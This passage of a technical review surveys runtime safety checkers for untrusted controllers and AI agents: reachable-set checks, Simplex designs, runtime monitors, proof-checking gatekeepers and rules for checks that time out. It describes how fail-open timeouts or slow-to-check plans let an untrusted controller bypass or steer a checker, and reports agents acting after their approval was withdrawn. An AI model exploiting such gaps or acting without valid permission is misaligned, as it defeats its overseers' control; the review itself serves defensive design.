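Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested the box algorithm on a one-tenth-scale car (*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, 2022). Before deployment, they identified a model of the car with four state variables and trained four steering controllers, which used camera images or laser measurements. They also gave the checker the positions of the walls and obstacles. Twenty times a second, the checker had 25 ms to compute the set of positions the car could reach in the next second if it held the proposed action. If the set touched an obstacle, a fallback controller took over and steered towards open gaps.

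This check lacks the final step of the cart's proof. Like a predictive filter without a terminal set, it may refuse an action too late, when the fallback no longer has room to turn or stop. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore enter a state from which it cannot avoid a collision.

In simulation, the car collided in 93 of 1,440 runs. Of those collisions, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with controllers trained to imitate another driving program. Musau and colleagues eliminated these collisions in later runs by computing reachable sets further ahead, because the simulated car needed longer to stop than the real one.

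The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs, but there were no obstacles on its track. The learned controllers drove only 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average, and the fallback drove the rest. At 1 m/s, the checker's one-second prediction covered 1 m, which was more than the width of most of the track. The prediction also kept the steering fixed for the whole second, so even a sensible turn could appear to end in a wall. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well the switching rule handles a learned controller.

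The checker ran under ordinary Linux on a small NVIDIA computer. With a 25 ms budget, it took 9 to 11 ms on average and missed less than 0.1 per cent of its deadlines. With a 10 ms budget, it missed up to 1.7 per cent. Musau and colleagues did not derive a worst-case execution time (WCET) because they considered doing so prohibitively difficult with this software.

### Keeping the proofs for later

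The checkers described so far discard each proof after use. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) proposes storing them. The design starts with a region in which the fallback is proved safe. When the untrusted controller would take the system outside that region, the program takes a small box around the predicted state and computes the fallback's trajectories from there. If every trajectory enters the known region without breaking a rule, the program adds the new states to the region. It can also add them if the trajectories return to sets it has already computed, because the system then stays in those sets forever.

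This gives a guarantee for unlimited time, and the next visit to the same states needs no new proof. The method also handles rules with a deadline. In an example with two connected water tanks, the controller must refill the second tank to 0.3 m within 30 time units whenever its level falls below 0.12 m.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, tested the method on simulated versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The fallback steers the car to the centre line and stops. On a desktop computer, the work took:

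| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Computing the initial region before the race | About 20 minutes |
| Testing whether an action stays in the region | About 10 ms |
| Proving a new part of the region safe | Under 1 s |

Most of the new proofs came in the first lap. Later, the program needed about 40 per lap, because the car never followed exactly the same path twice. Larger boxes cover more states per proof but are harder to prove safe. Over seven and a half laps, enlarging the boxes fourfold cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803, but the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123.

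A proof that takes nearly a second is too slow for most control periods. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore suggest letting the fallback take over while the proof runs in the background, so that the result is ready for the next visit. The 2025 version can also repair the fallback by searching for a short sequence of actions that leads back to the known region. Ten laps with repair took 4 hours for the Spielberg track and 18 for Silverstone, so they recommend running the repair in a simulator before deployment.

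### Predicting what other road users may do

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) extends the study of the scale-model car by adding opponents, and assumes that each one keeps its speed and direction for the next moment. That assumption fails if an opponent brakes. Online verification for road vehicles instead computes every place that another road user could occupy.

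Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s, 50 m behind another car driving at 15 m/s. The lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It will be 61 to 66 m from the rear car's current position after one second, and 64 to 84 m from it after two. If the rules forbid reversing, the lead car cannot stop less than 64 m from that position. The rear car may therefore plan to hold its speed for one second and then brake at 5 m/s², because it would stop after 60 m. If it held its speed for 1.3 s before braking, it would need 66 m, and the check would fail.

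In 2014, Matthias Althoff and John Dolan published a method that compares such sets with the places the automated vehicle could occupy, given sensor noise and disturbances. If the two do not overlap at any moment, the plan is safe. They demonstrated the method in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

Christian Pek and colleagues extended the approach to urban traffic in 2020. Their verifier accepts a planned trajectory only if it comes with a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, that avoids a collision whatever other road users legally do. If the verifier cannot verify the next plan, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre already verified. In tests on critical situations recorded in real traffic, the vehicle followed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users.

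The proof shows that the vehicle will not cause an accident if the models are right and other people obey the assumed rules. A driver who runs a red light may leave the predicted set. Allowing for every illegal manoeuvre would make the set so large that the vehicle could hardly move in traffic.

Systems that plan with language models are also starting to use zonotope checks. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) combines these checks with language-model proposals for teams of robots, and makes the safety margins depend on the confidence of a model that interprets images.

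### Recomputing the whole safe set

With fast enough hardware, the checker can compute a new safe set for all states whenever the surroundings change. *Real-Time Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems With An FPGA* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit that does this on a programmable chip (an FPGA). For a car model with four state variables, the circuit solved the Hamilton-Jacobi equation five times a second, up to 16 times faster than an optimised program on an ordinary processor. Weekly and Bayen's GPU solver takes a similar time for four variables. The FPGA has the advantage of a deterministic computing time, which makes the delay much easier to bound.

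Five updates a second is still slow for a car in traffic. The table can take up to 0.4 s to include a new obstacle, and a car at 20 m/s covers 8 m in that time. Until the new table is ready, the checker needs either a margin for obstacles that may appear or a faster check of the car's own planned path.

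## Can every action carry its own proof?

Users have to trust a program that computes reachable sets during operation, because a mistake in it could make an unsafe action look safe. Alternatively, an untrusted program can do the difficult reasoning and submit a proof with each action, and a much smaller trusted program can check the proof.

Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking it. Suppose the car can choose among five accelerations at each of ten steps, and only one of the 9,765,625 possible plans avoids every obstacle. Finding that plan may take millions of simulations, but checking it takes one. Formal proofs can also be much easier to check than to find, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A simple program can therefore check the whole proof, even if a neural network found it.

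### Proof-carrying code

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied this idea to software from untrusted sources. Suppose an operating system lets users install small programs in its core, where a faulty one could corrupt the whole machine. The system's designers publish a safety policy that defines, for example, which memory a program may read. Installation then has four steps:

1. The producer compiles the program and adds loop invariants, which are statements that hold each time the program goes round a loop.
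2. Producer and receiver both run a short procedure that turns the machine code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
4. The receiver checks the proof and can then run the program any number of times without further safety checks.

The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

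An earlier paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), used the method for packet filters, which select data arriving from a network. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 ms. Spread over a million packets, 3 ms is 3 ns per packet. A controller that needs a new proof for every action can't spread out the checking time like this, and each check has to finish before the action's deadline.

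### One theorem for all actions

For the car, the proofs for different actions would be almost identical, because only the distance, speed and acceleration change. Engineers can therefore prove one theorem for all values and leave only a numerical test for run time. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives this test automatically from the model used in the safety proof. The paper's main example is a water tank, but the same steps work for the car.

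The car's model alternates between a controller and the physics:

- The controller either brakes at rate b or chooses any acceleration a between −b and A. It may choose freely only if d ≥ v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(vε + Aε²/2).
- For at most ε seconds, d then falls at rate v and v changes at rate a. The car cannot reverse.

The distance d must cover the stopping distance plus the car's delay margin, where ε is the delay. Before deployment, engineers prove that no run of this model hits the obstacle. As in Ishii's work on Autoware, the model represents the untrusted controller only by the range of choices open to it, and engineers can do the proof in KeYmaera X.

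Let d and v be the values before a control cycle. Let a⁺ be the chosen acceleration, t⁺ the time that has passed, and d⁺ and v⁺ the values afterwards. If some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones, the safety theorem applies to what the car just did. This is hard to test directly, because the model contains free choices, differential equations and endless repetition. The theorem prover removes them step by step:

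1. It replaces the endless repetition with a single cycle. A change that one cycle can explain is also possible in the repeated model.
2. It turns the controller's two options into an "or", and the free choice into "there is an acceleration a such that …".
3. It solves the differential equations. After t seconds, the speed is v + at and the distance is d − vt − at²/2.
4. It replaces the unknown a and t with the recorded a⁺ and t⁺, so there is nothing left to search for.
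5. It reduces the requirement that the speed never be negative to a check at the start and end of the cycle.

The controller's part of the model becomes a test called the controller monitor:

a⁺ = −b, or both −b ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and d ≥ v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(vε + Aε²/2).

The model monitor adds the physics:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, v ≥ 0, v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 and d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺t⁺²/2.

The checker evaluates the controller monitor before each action.

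Deciding whether a formula of this kind holds for all values can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating it for known values takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer's safety proof for an adaptive cruise control has 969 steps, while the controller monitor has 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. At ten cycles each, the operations would take about 8 µs on a 100 MHz processor.

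### Detecting departures from the model

The model monitor can detect a problem even when every command was allowed. Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle and coasting at 20 m/s. After 0.1 s, it should be 58 m away. If it measures 57.5 m, either the obstacle is approaching at 5 m/s or a measurement is wrong.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank whose controller ran every 2 s. At 4 s, the controller ordered too much inflow, and the controller monitor blocked the command. From 12 s, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had ordered. The controller monitor could not detect this, but the model monitor did at 14 s, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

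Detection may come too late. If the obstacle approached at 5 m/s, the gap would shrink by 60 m during the 4 s the car needs to stop, but only 57.5 m is left. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which approves an action only if the system would stay safe until the next check under every deviation within a stated bound. No monitor can guarantee safety if the deviation is unbounded.

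The equations for v⁺ and d⁺ are also too strict for real sensors, so the fallback would trigger constantly. Engineers have to include measurement errors and disturbances in the model and prove that the model is safe with them included.

### From a formula to machine code

The monitors use real numbers, but processors round them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that represents each number by an interval of 32-bit integers that is certain to contain it, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the car's distance is between 42.7 and 42.9 m and it needs 42.8 m, the result is unknown, and the checker uses the fallback. The tool uses CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, to translate the checker into verified machine code.

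The result was tested on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of up to 0.22 s. The robot could drive only if it was at least 5.5 cm from an obstacle, the furthest it could travel in one cycle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm away, even when a faulty controller sped the robot up near the obstacle.

The test of the physics is less strict than an equation. It requires only that the robot still have enough room for the rest of the cycle, so an obstacle that moves away doesn't trigger an alarm. If the test fails, the safety proof no longer applies, so the program leaves its control loop and hands over to unverified emergency code.

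The proof covers what the machine code computes, but not how long the code takes to run. A cycle took 180 to 220 ms, mostly to read the distance sensor through a Python program. The checker detects that a cycle has exceeded the model's time limit only afterwards, so a full guarantee also requires a known worst-case execution time (WCET). Bohrer and colleagues made the timing more predictable by clearing unused memory in every cycle. Users also have to trust the sensor software and the barrier that keeps the untrusted controller out of the checker's memory. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that later work made the method more robust and extended it to more kinds of model.

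### NASA's proof of the Simplex design

ModelPlex derives a checker for one particular model. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general rule for Simplex at NASA, using the theorem prover PVS. Let S be the safety property and M the condition for leaving the untrusted controller in charge. G is a handover condition that engineers choose. The checker tests M at least every τ seconds. S always holds if engineers can prove three statements:

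- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- If the untrusted controller starts in a safe state and never runs for more than τ seconds after a successful test, S continues to hold, and M or G holds when it stops.
- Whenever G holds, the fallback can take over and keep S true forever.

In the paper's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stay a set distance away from a wall. The proof assumes only that the untrusted controller accelerates at no more than A and that the fallback brakes at A. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that they needed a limit on τ, and they used √(r/A), where r is the room available. With 80 m of room and A at 5 m/s², the limit is 4 s. In that time the vehicle can reach 20 m/s and cover 40 m, which leaves exactly the 40 m it needs to stop.

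In a second paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel and colleagues added rules for returning control to the untrusted controller and applied the framework to drones. In one example, a drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by moving sideways by a distance D with acceleration A. The proof requires τ to be shorter than √(2D/A), the time this manoeuvre takes. For D = 10 m and A = 5 m/s², this is 2 s.

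### Lean as a gatekeeper for AI agents

Lean is a programming language that people also use to write mathematical proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks the proofs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using Lean to control AI agents in finance. An AI system translates the firm's policies from English into Lean in advance. When an agent tries to buy 50,000 shares, for example, a gatekeeper turns the order into a mathematical statement that the order complies with the policies. The order goes through only if Lean can prove the statement.

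Rashie expects this to take microseconds and cites an average of 5 µs from Amazon Web Services. The figure comes from tests of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. As Rashie describes them, the tests ran access requests through a Lean model of Cedar, which took 5 µs per request, and through the equivalent Rust code, which took 7 µs. Such tests compare the two programs' answers. Running the Lean model on a request produces a decision to allow or deny access, without the kernel checking a new proof.

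The 5 µs figure therefore supports ModelPlex's approach, in which engineers prove general theorems in advance and the checker only evaluates a test. The same approach would work for a limit on trade size, because the gatekeeper only has to compare two numbers.

A Lean proof also can't establish that the Lean version of a policy means what the firm intended. Rashie considers the translation the system's main vulnerability, because an attacker who manipulates it could produce valid Lean code with the wrong meaning.

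### How long does Lean take to check a new proof?

In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) timed Lean on 5,000 proofs of competition problems, running eight at a time on a cloud server. When Lean restarted for each proof, the median check took 5.14 s, most of it spent loading Mathlib, a library of over 250,000 theorems. Keeping Mathlib in memory reduced the median to 1.05 s on their own service and 0.75 s on another. Even then, one proof in ten took about 6 s or more, and five proofs did not finish within 150 s.

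A Lean file can compile without proving the intended statement. It may leave a gap marked "sorry", add a false axiom or prove an easier theorem. Xin and colleagues' strict checker checks for these problems and took a median of 0.97 s on another 1,000 requests, but it does not protect against code that inserts unchecked statements directly into Lean's records. Two other tools protect against this by checking everything again, with median times of 10.1 s and 95.7 s. The slower one failed to finish 62 of the 1,000 requests within ten minutes. If an untrusted controller might exploit loopholes, the checker needs this protection or a simpler proof format that doesn't let the controller submit code.

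| Task | Time | Checks a new proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Run Cedar's Lean model on a request | 5 µs (average) | No |
| Check a packet filter's proof in 1996 | 1–3 ms | Yes |
| Check a Lean proof with Mathlib in memory | 0.75–1.05 s (median) | Yes |
| Start Lean, load Mathlib and check a proof | 5.14 s (median) | Yes |
| Check a Lean proof with the slowest strict tool | 95.7 s (median) | Yes |

The Lean times include more than the kernel's work. Lean proofs usually contain tactics, short commands that make Lean work out the detailed steps, so each check repeats some of the search. A proof about a trading limit would also be much simpler than one from a mathematics competition, and might not need Mathlib. Special-purpose checking could therefore be far faster. But the quickest median in these tests is 150,000 times the figure that Rashie cites, and longer than the 0.69 s that the car has at 60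 m from the obstacle. A one-second wait for a proof adds little to the minutes that an AI agent spends writing a program.

### When a proof expires before the action

A proof about an action depends on facts that can change before the action takes effect. The car's theorem includes a safety margin for such changes, which works because physics limits how much the distance can change in ε seconds. A manager can withdraw an approval at any moment, so a similar margin can't protect against that change.

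*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents. Suppose an agent has permission to install a new version of a program, and the owner withdraws that permission while the agent is preparing the installation. The program has not changed, so a check of its version number succeeds, and the agent installs it without permission. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about related faults in three agent products. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten an approved script.

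Checking each fact separately is not enough, even immediately before the action. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a customer's file. The file is then updated to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but later withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still active, and a record from the second correctly gives the current version as 8. A checker that looks separately for an active approval and a correct version number would accept the change to version 8, although the only active approval is for version 7.

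Santos-Grueiro therefore requires one complete justification for the exact action, with all its parts issued for the same approval. The service that carries out the action must check the justification and make the change in one indivisible step. If another service manages approvals, it can issue a single-use reservation that expires after a set time.

In tests with five language models, agents that weren't told that an approval had been withdrawn mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. Services with the new check refused such actions. The check added 0.17 to 0.63 ms to a typical decision. It needs no new proof because Santos-Grueiro had already proved the method's properties in Lean. The guarantee holds only if the policy lists every relevant fact, the services that issue approvals are honest, and every action goes through the check.

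The same idea can make a slow proof usable. An agent might spend a minute proving that a payment is allowed if the account holds at least £10,000 and version 12 of the policy is in force. That theorem remains true whatever happens to the account. When the payment is due, the bank only has to check the balance and the version number.

### Which actions need a new proof?

If engineers know the form of a rule in advance, they can usually reduce it to a fixed test, as with braking distances, trading limits and access requests. A new proof for each action would only make the check slower and give the user more software to trust.

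A new proof is worthwhile when an action raises a new mathematical question with too many cases to test. Suppose an AI agent proposes changing a company's access rules. Deciding one access request under the new rules takes microseconds, but the company also needs to know whether any request could ever let an outsider open customer records. The answer depends on how the new rules interact, so each proposed change needs its own proof. So does each new program that will run inside an operating system. Both can usually wait seconds or minutes for a proof, which then covers every later use.

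A fast controller can benefit in the same way if the proof covers a whole plan. Like the vehicle with fail-safe manoeuvres that Pek and colleagues tested, a car would keep to its last verified plan until an untrusted planner had found a proof for the next one. In each control cycle, the checker then only has to test whether the car is still within the limits assumed in the proof.

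## What should happen when a check does not finish?

A proof search, reachable-set computation or optimisation solver can run out of time. The machine still has to do something in the next control period, so its designers need a rule for late checks.

### Three verdicts and four rules

By the deadline, a check may have proved an action safe, proved it unsafe or left it undecided. A checker that simulates a plan exactly can prove it unsafe by finding a collision. A checker that computes reachable sets usually can't, because the set may contain positions that the car will never reach. If the set touches an obstacle, the action remains undecided even though the check finished on time.

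Designers can choose among four rules for an action whose check does not finish. Suppose the car is 45 m from the obstacle, traveling at 20 m/s and braking gently at 2 m/s². The untrusted controller now proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and neither the check of this action nor any later check finishes.

| Rule | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the action anyway | Accelerates at 2 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 24 m/s |
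| Block the action | Coasts, because motor and brakes receive no command | Hits it at 20 m/s |
| Hold the last action | Keeps braking at 2 m/s² | Hits it at about 15 m/s |
| Switch to the fallback controller | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Stops 5 m short |

One late check would be harmless under all four rules, because the car has 5 m to spare. The rules differ when several late checks come in a row. Executing the action anyway also lets the untrusted controller bypass the checker, because an unsafe action will be executed if it takes too long to check.

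### When is blocking safe?

Default-deny blocks any action whose check has not finished, but it does not specify what the system should do instead. If a bank's checker doesn't finish, the bank refuses the transfer and the account stays as it was. The customer may miss a payment, but no money goes to the wrong place. An aircraft, however, keeps moving when its checker blocks a command, and could hit an obstacle that the command would have avoided. Default-deny is therefore sound only if the system stays safe while it receives no approved action.

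Some robots stand still when a check does not finish. *AGM* (2026) describes a robot whose checks run on another computer. If the connection fails, the robot gets an error marker instead of a verdict, holds its position and tries again after a pause. A longer timeout ends the wait if the robot is stuck.

A moving vehicle needs a fallback with its own safety proof. In *AutoAgent0*'s (2026) driving system, a recovery trajectory must pass a check before the vehicle follows it. If none passes, the vehicle brakes, but the braking doesn't have to pass the same check and has no comparable assurance.

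### Storing a proved plan

Ordinary Simplex requires proof before deployment that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement with a design called Black-Box Simplex, which Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA cites. This design is the most complete answer to late checks, because the checker always has a plan in memory that it has already proved safe from the current state.

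The plan is a list of commands. A list is permanently safe if the system can carry out its commands in order, then repeat the last one forever, and never reach an unacceptable state under any disturbance in the world model. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. A backup planner, which also needs no proof, extends the action into a list of commands that begins with it.
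3. If the checker proves in time that the new list is permanently safe, it replaces the stored list. Otherwise, the stored list stays.
4. The system carries out the first command on the stored list and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.

For the car, a list can be as short as "coast, brake fully". The car can't reverse, so repeating the second command brings it to rest and keeps it there. Suppose the car is 45 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, with a control period of 0.1 s. Coasting for one period would bring it to 43 m, and it needs 40 m to brake, so the checker approves the list and the car coasts. At 43 m the checker approves the same list again, and the car coasts to 41 m with "brake fully" in memory. If the next check hasn't finished by then, the car brakes and stops 1 m short of the obstacle.

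### The safety and transparency theorems

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, the extended journal version by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, proves that the system is safe whatever the untrusted controller and the backup planner do. The proof shows by induction that the stored list is always permanently safe from the current state.

The stored list of commands is permanently safe at the start, because engineers supply the first list and prove it safe from the starting state. In each cycle, the checker either keeps the stored list or replaces it with another permanently safe one. When the system carries out the first command, the remaining list is permanently safe from the new state, because the proof already covered every disturbance that could have led there. The stored list is therefore permanently safe in every cycle, and the system never reaches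 an unacceptable state. A late check has the same effect as a rejection, so the proof doesn't need a separate case for it.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The untrusted controller's action takes effect in every cycle if three conditions hold:

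- In every state that occurs, the proposed action leads only to states from which some permanently safe list exists.
- The backup planner always finds a permanently safe list that begins with the proposed action, if there is one.
- The checker accepts every permanently safe list.

Real systems rarely meet the last two conditions. Planners miss solutions, reachable sets are too large, and a checker that sometimes runs out of time doesn't accept every safe list. The safety theorem covers late checks, but the transparency theorem assumes that every check finishes on time.

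### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem requires a correct checker and an accurate world model. The four steps also treat the state as fixed while the planner and checker work. Suppose the checker measures 43 m to the obstacle, and the car coasts for the 0.1 s the checker takes to approve "coast, brake fully". The car is then 41 m away when it starts the list. It coasts to 39 m, brakes, and hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

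The remedy is to check one period ahead. While the check runs, the car carries out the next command on the stored list, so the checker can predict the state at the end of the period and start its proof there. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) uses this method. The robot has a fixed time to choose its next trajectory while it follows the previous one. Every trajectory ends with braking to a stop, so the robot stops if it doesn't find a new one in time.

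Finally, the switch to the stored list must happen on time. A timer has to stop the check, and the next command has to reach the motors. Safety requires a bound on the worst-case execution time (WCET) of this switch, but not of the check. The switch takes a few instructions, so its WCET is far easier to bound than that of a reachability computation.

### Tests with robots

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the design in simulations of robots that start at rest on a circle and must cross to the opposite side. The untrusted controller and the backup planner both use model predictive control, and Sheikhi and colleagues limited the number of solver iterations to make them fail. The robots must stay at least 1.7 units apart, and the control period is 0.3 s. The first stored list contains only zero accelerations, so it leaves every robot where it is.

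With seven robots, the backup planner produced an unsafe list at the eleventh step. The checker rejected it, and the stored list took all seven out of danger. In a test with twelve robots, the checker rejected ten lists. All twelve still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The checker can also account for uncertainty by computing reachable sets. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, this took a laptop about 1.5 ms with sensor errors and 2 ms with disturbances. Both times are less than 1 per cent of the control period, but they are measured times and don't include planning time.

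This checker's correctness is a strong assumption. After the last command on the list, the robots continue in straight lines, and the checker requires that no two of these lines cross ahead of the robots. Two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart would pass this test and then come closer than 1.7 units. The checker could rule this out by calculating each pair's closest approach, which takes only a few multiplications.

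### Do fifteen aircraft fit into two seconds?

The second case study uses a detailed simulation of F-16s, with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start on a circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second, where they would collide under the untrusted controller. The backup planner uses neural networks that imitate a large table of collision-avoidance advice for two aircraft. In a test of these networks with three aircraft and no checker, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the checker and a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet.

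With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. The half foot to spare is enough in a simulation where the checker and the aircraft use the same equations. At 807 feet per second, a real aircraft covers half a foot in 0.6 ms, so it would need a margin for errors in timing and measurement.

The checker has to decide every two seconds. On the laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If fifteen aircraft share one processor core, the speed falls to 55/15, or about 3.7 times real time, so the computer can simulate about 7.3 seconds of flight for each aircraft in two seconds.

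The plans have to be longer than that. The checker accepts a list only if it ends with all the distances between aircraft growing for several seconds. The fifteen aircraft start on a circle 90,000 feet across. Even if they all turned the same way at once at 3 degrees per second, the fastest rate the networks can command, the distances would not begin to grow for about 24 s. Simulating 24 s of flight for fifteen aircraft takes 24 × 15/55, or about 6.5 s. That is more than three times the decision period, and the networks still have to run for every pair of aircraft.

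With a core for each aircraft, the same simulation would take about 0.44 s, and compiled code would be faster than the Python that Sheikhi and colleagues used. A real-time version therefore seems possible, but the study gives no times for complete checks, so it is unclear whether they would finish within two seconds. Its results are evidence that the design keeps fifteen aircraft apart if the checks finish.

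### What late checks cost

If every check ran late, the fifteen aircraft would follow their first stored list and fly clockwise circles forever. They would be safe but never get anywhere. Sheikhi and colleagues accept that their design doesn't suit systems with frequent timeouts.

Late checks reduce the car's average acceleration. Suppose the car is on an empty road and accelerates at 2 m/s² for one period whenever a check succeeds, but brakes at 5 m/s² for one period whenever a check runs late. If a fraction p of the checks run late, its average acceleration is 2 − 7p m/s². With one late check in ten, this is 1.3 m/s². If more than two in seven run late, the car slows to a standstill.

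The untrusted controller can influence p. An attacker who took over the controller could submit only plans that take a long time to check. The car's guarantee would still hold, but the attacker would decide when the car brakes. This can be dangerous if other drivers don't behave as the world model assumes. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup plans for self-driving vehicles, warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision in such cases.

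A gentler fallback reduces this danger but makes the checker intervene earlier. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which uses the same induction for road vehicles, describes this trade-off. Comfortable manoeuvres take longer to reach a safe state, so the checker has to predict further ahead and becomes too cautious.

In Black-Box Simplex, switching back to the untrusted controller is always safe, because it happens only after a new proof from the current state, but the system may still make no progress. With many robots on the circle, Sheikhi and colleagues often saw the untrusted controller regain control for a few steps, lose it, and repeat this indefinitely. In repeated tests, only 8 per cent of robots reached their targets on average when there were twelve, and none did when there were thirteen or more. The successful run with twelve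 robots and ten rejections was therefore unusual.

This happened because one pair of robots in conflict made all the others follow their stored lists too. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore let the checker combine the proposed and stored lists. It replaces one robot's commands in the proposed list with that robot's stored ones and checks again, repeating this until the combination passes. The share of robots that reached their targets rose to 99 per cent with twelve robots and 94 per cent with thirteen, but was only 59 per cent with sixteen. Each decision may now need as many checks as there are robots. If time runs out, all the robots follow their stored lists.

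### Reducing the number of late checks

A fast, coarse check can handle most cases. For the car, the arithmetic test with a generous margin takes microseconds and approves every action when the obstacle is far away. The checker needs an accurate reachable set only near the limit, and an anytime algorithm can refine that set as long as time allows.

Engineers can also limit how long each component can run. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest a time limit for the controllers, with a default list of commands to use if one of them enters an infinite loop and returns nothing. They also suggest running the controllers on dedicated hardware, so that a crash can't affect the checker. This keeps the untrusted controller from using up the checker's processor time, but the controller can still slow the checker down by proposing plans that are hard to check.

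If a system can't finish checking a whole plan, it can still check the individual steps. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents that use software tools. It tries to verify an agent's entire plan in advance, but may run out of permitted attempts before it has checked the plan against every rule. A monitor therefore checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule.

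A late answer can also cause trouble if the system mistakes it for the answer to a newer question. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) describes a malware scanner that switches to an older checker when the main one takes too long. The scanner numbers each attempt and discards any reply with an old number. A controller needs the same precaution, because otherwise it could mistake a late "safe" for one action as approval of the next.

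### What deployed authorisation systems do

Software that authorises requests also needs a rule for an unavailable checker. Engineers say that a system fails closed if it then refuses requests, and fails open if it allows them. The defaults differ:

| System | What it controls | Default after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Changes to a cluster of computers | Refuse |
| OPA Gatekeeper 3.17 | Company rules for Kubernetes clusters | Allow |
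| Envoy | Network requests to a service | Refuse |
| Claude Code hooks | An AI agent's tool calls | Don't block |
| Claude Agent SDK callbacks | An AI agent's tool calls | Block |

According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, an external checker has 10 s to respond by default, and administrators can set any limit from 1 to 30 s. A sample configuration in Envoy's *External Authorization* allows only 0.25 s. Kubernetes administrators can also write simple conditions that determine which requests need the slow check.

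Rejecting requests whose checks do not finish can stop a cluster from repairing itself. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a checker that blocks the request to restart it on another machine. It also describes two checkers that must each approve the other's restart, so neither can start if both are down. Administrators can avoid this by exempting the checkers' own programs from the checks. A sample configuration exempts users who have a special emergency permission.

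Failing open is less risky if another check follows before the request takes effect. Kubernetes recommends failing open for programs that modify requests, provided a separate checker examines the final version. Gatekeeper relies on a later audit instead. OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that the rules go unenforced while the checker is down, and that the audit should then find whatever got through. A later audit is enough for a missing label, which someone can add the next day, but it can't restore deleted data.

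Claude Code, a programming agent, can run a user's own script before each tool call. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a script that times out doesn't block the call, which then goes through the agent's ordinary permission rules. A user who relies on the script as a safety check has to set its failure option to "block". This option has no effect on scripts that run in the background.

Whether a check should fail open or closed can also depend on the risk. Kubernetes' *Secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) suggests failing closed for critical controls and open for the rest. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes the same for AI agents, and adds logging and reviewing every action that goes through unchecked. It also proposes switching the whole system to a restricted mode after repeated timeouts.

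A timeout can also come after the action has started. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that the outcome may then be unknown. If a bank's reply to a transfer request never arrives, the money may or may not have moved, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. An approval that works only once prevents the second payment.

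## How does uncertainty about the current state weaken a runtime check?

An online check proves safety only for the state it is given. If the sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 43 m when it is really 39 m, the check can be correct for 43 m and the car can still crash.

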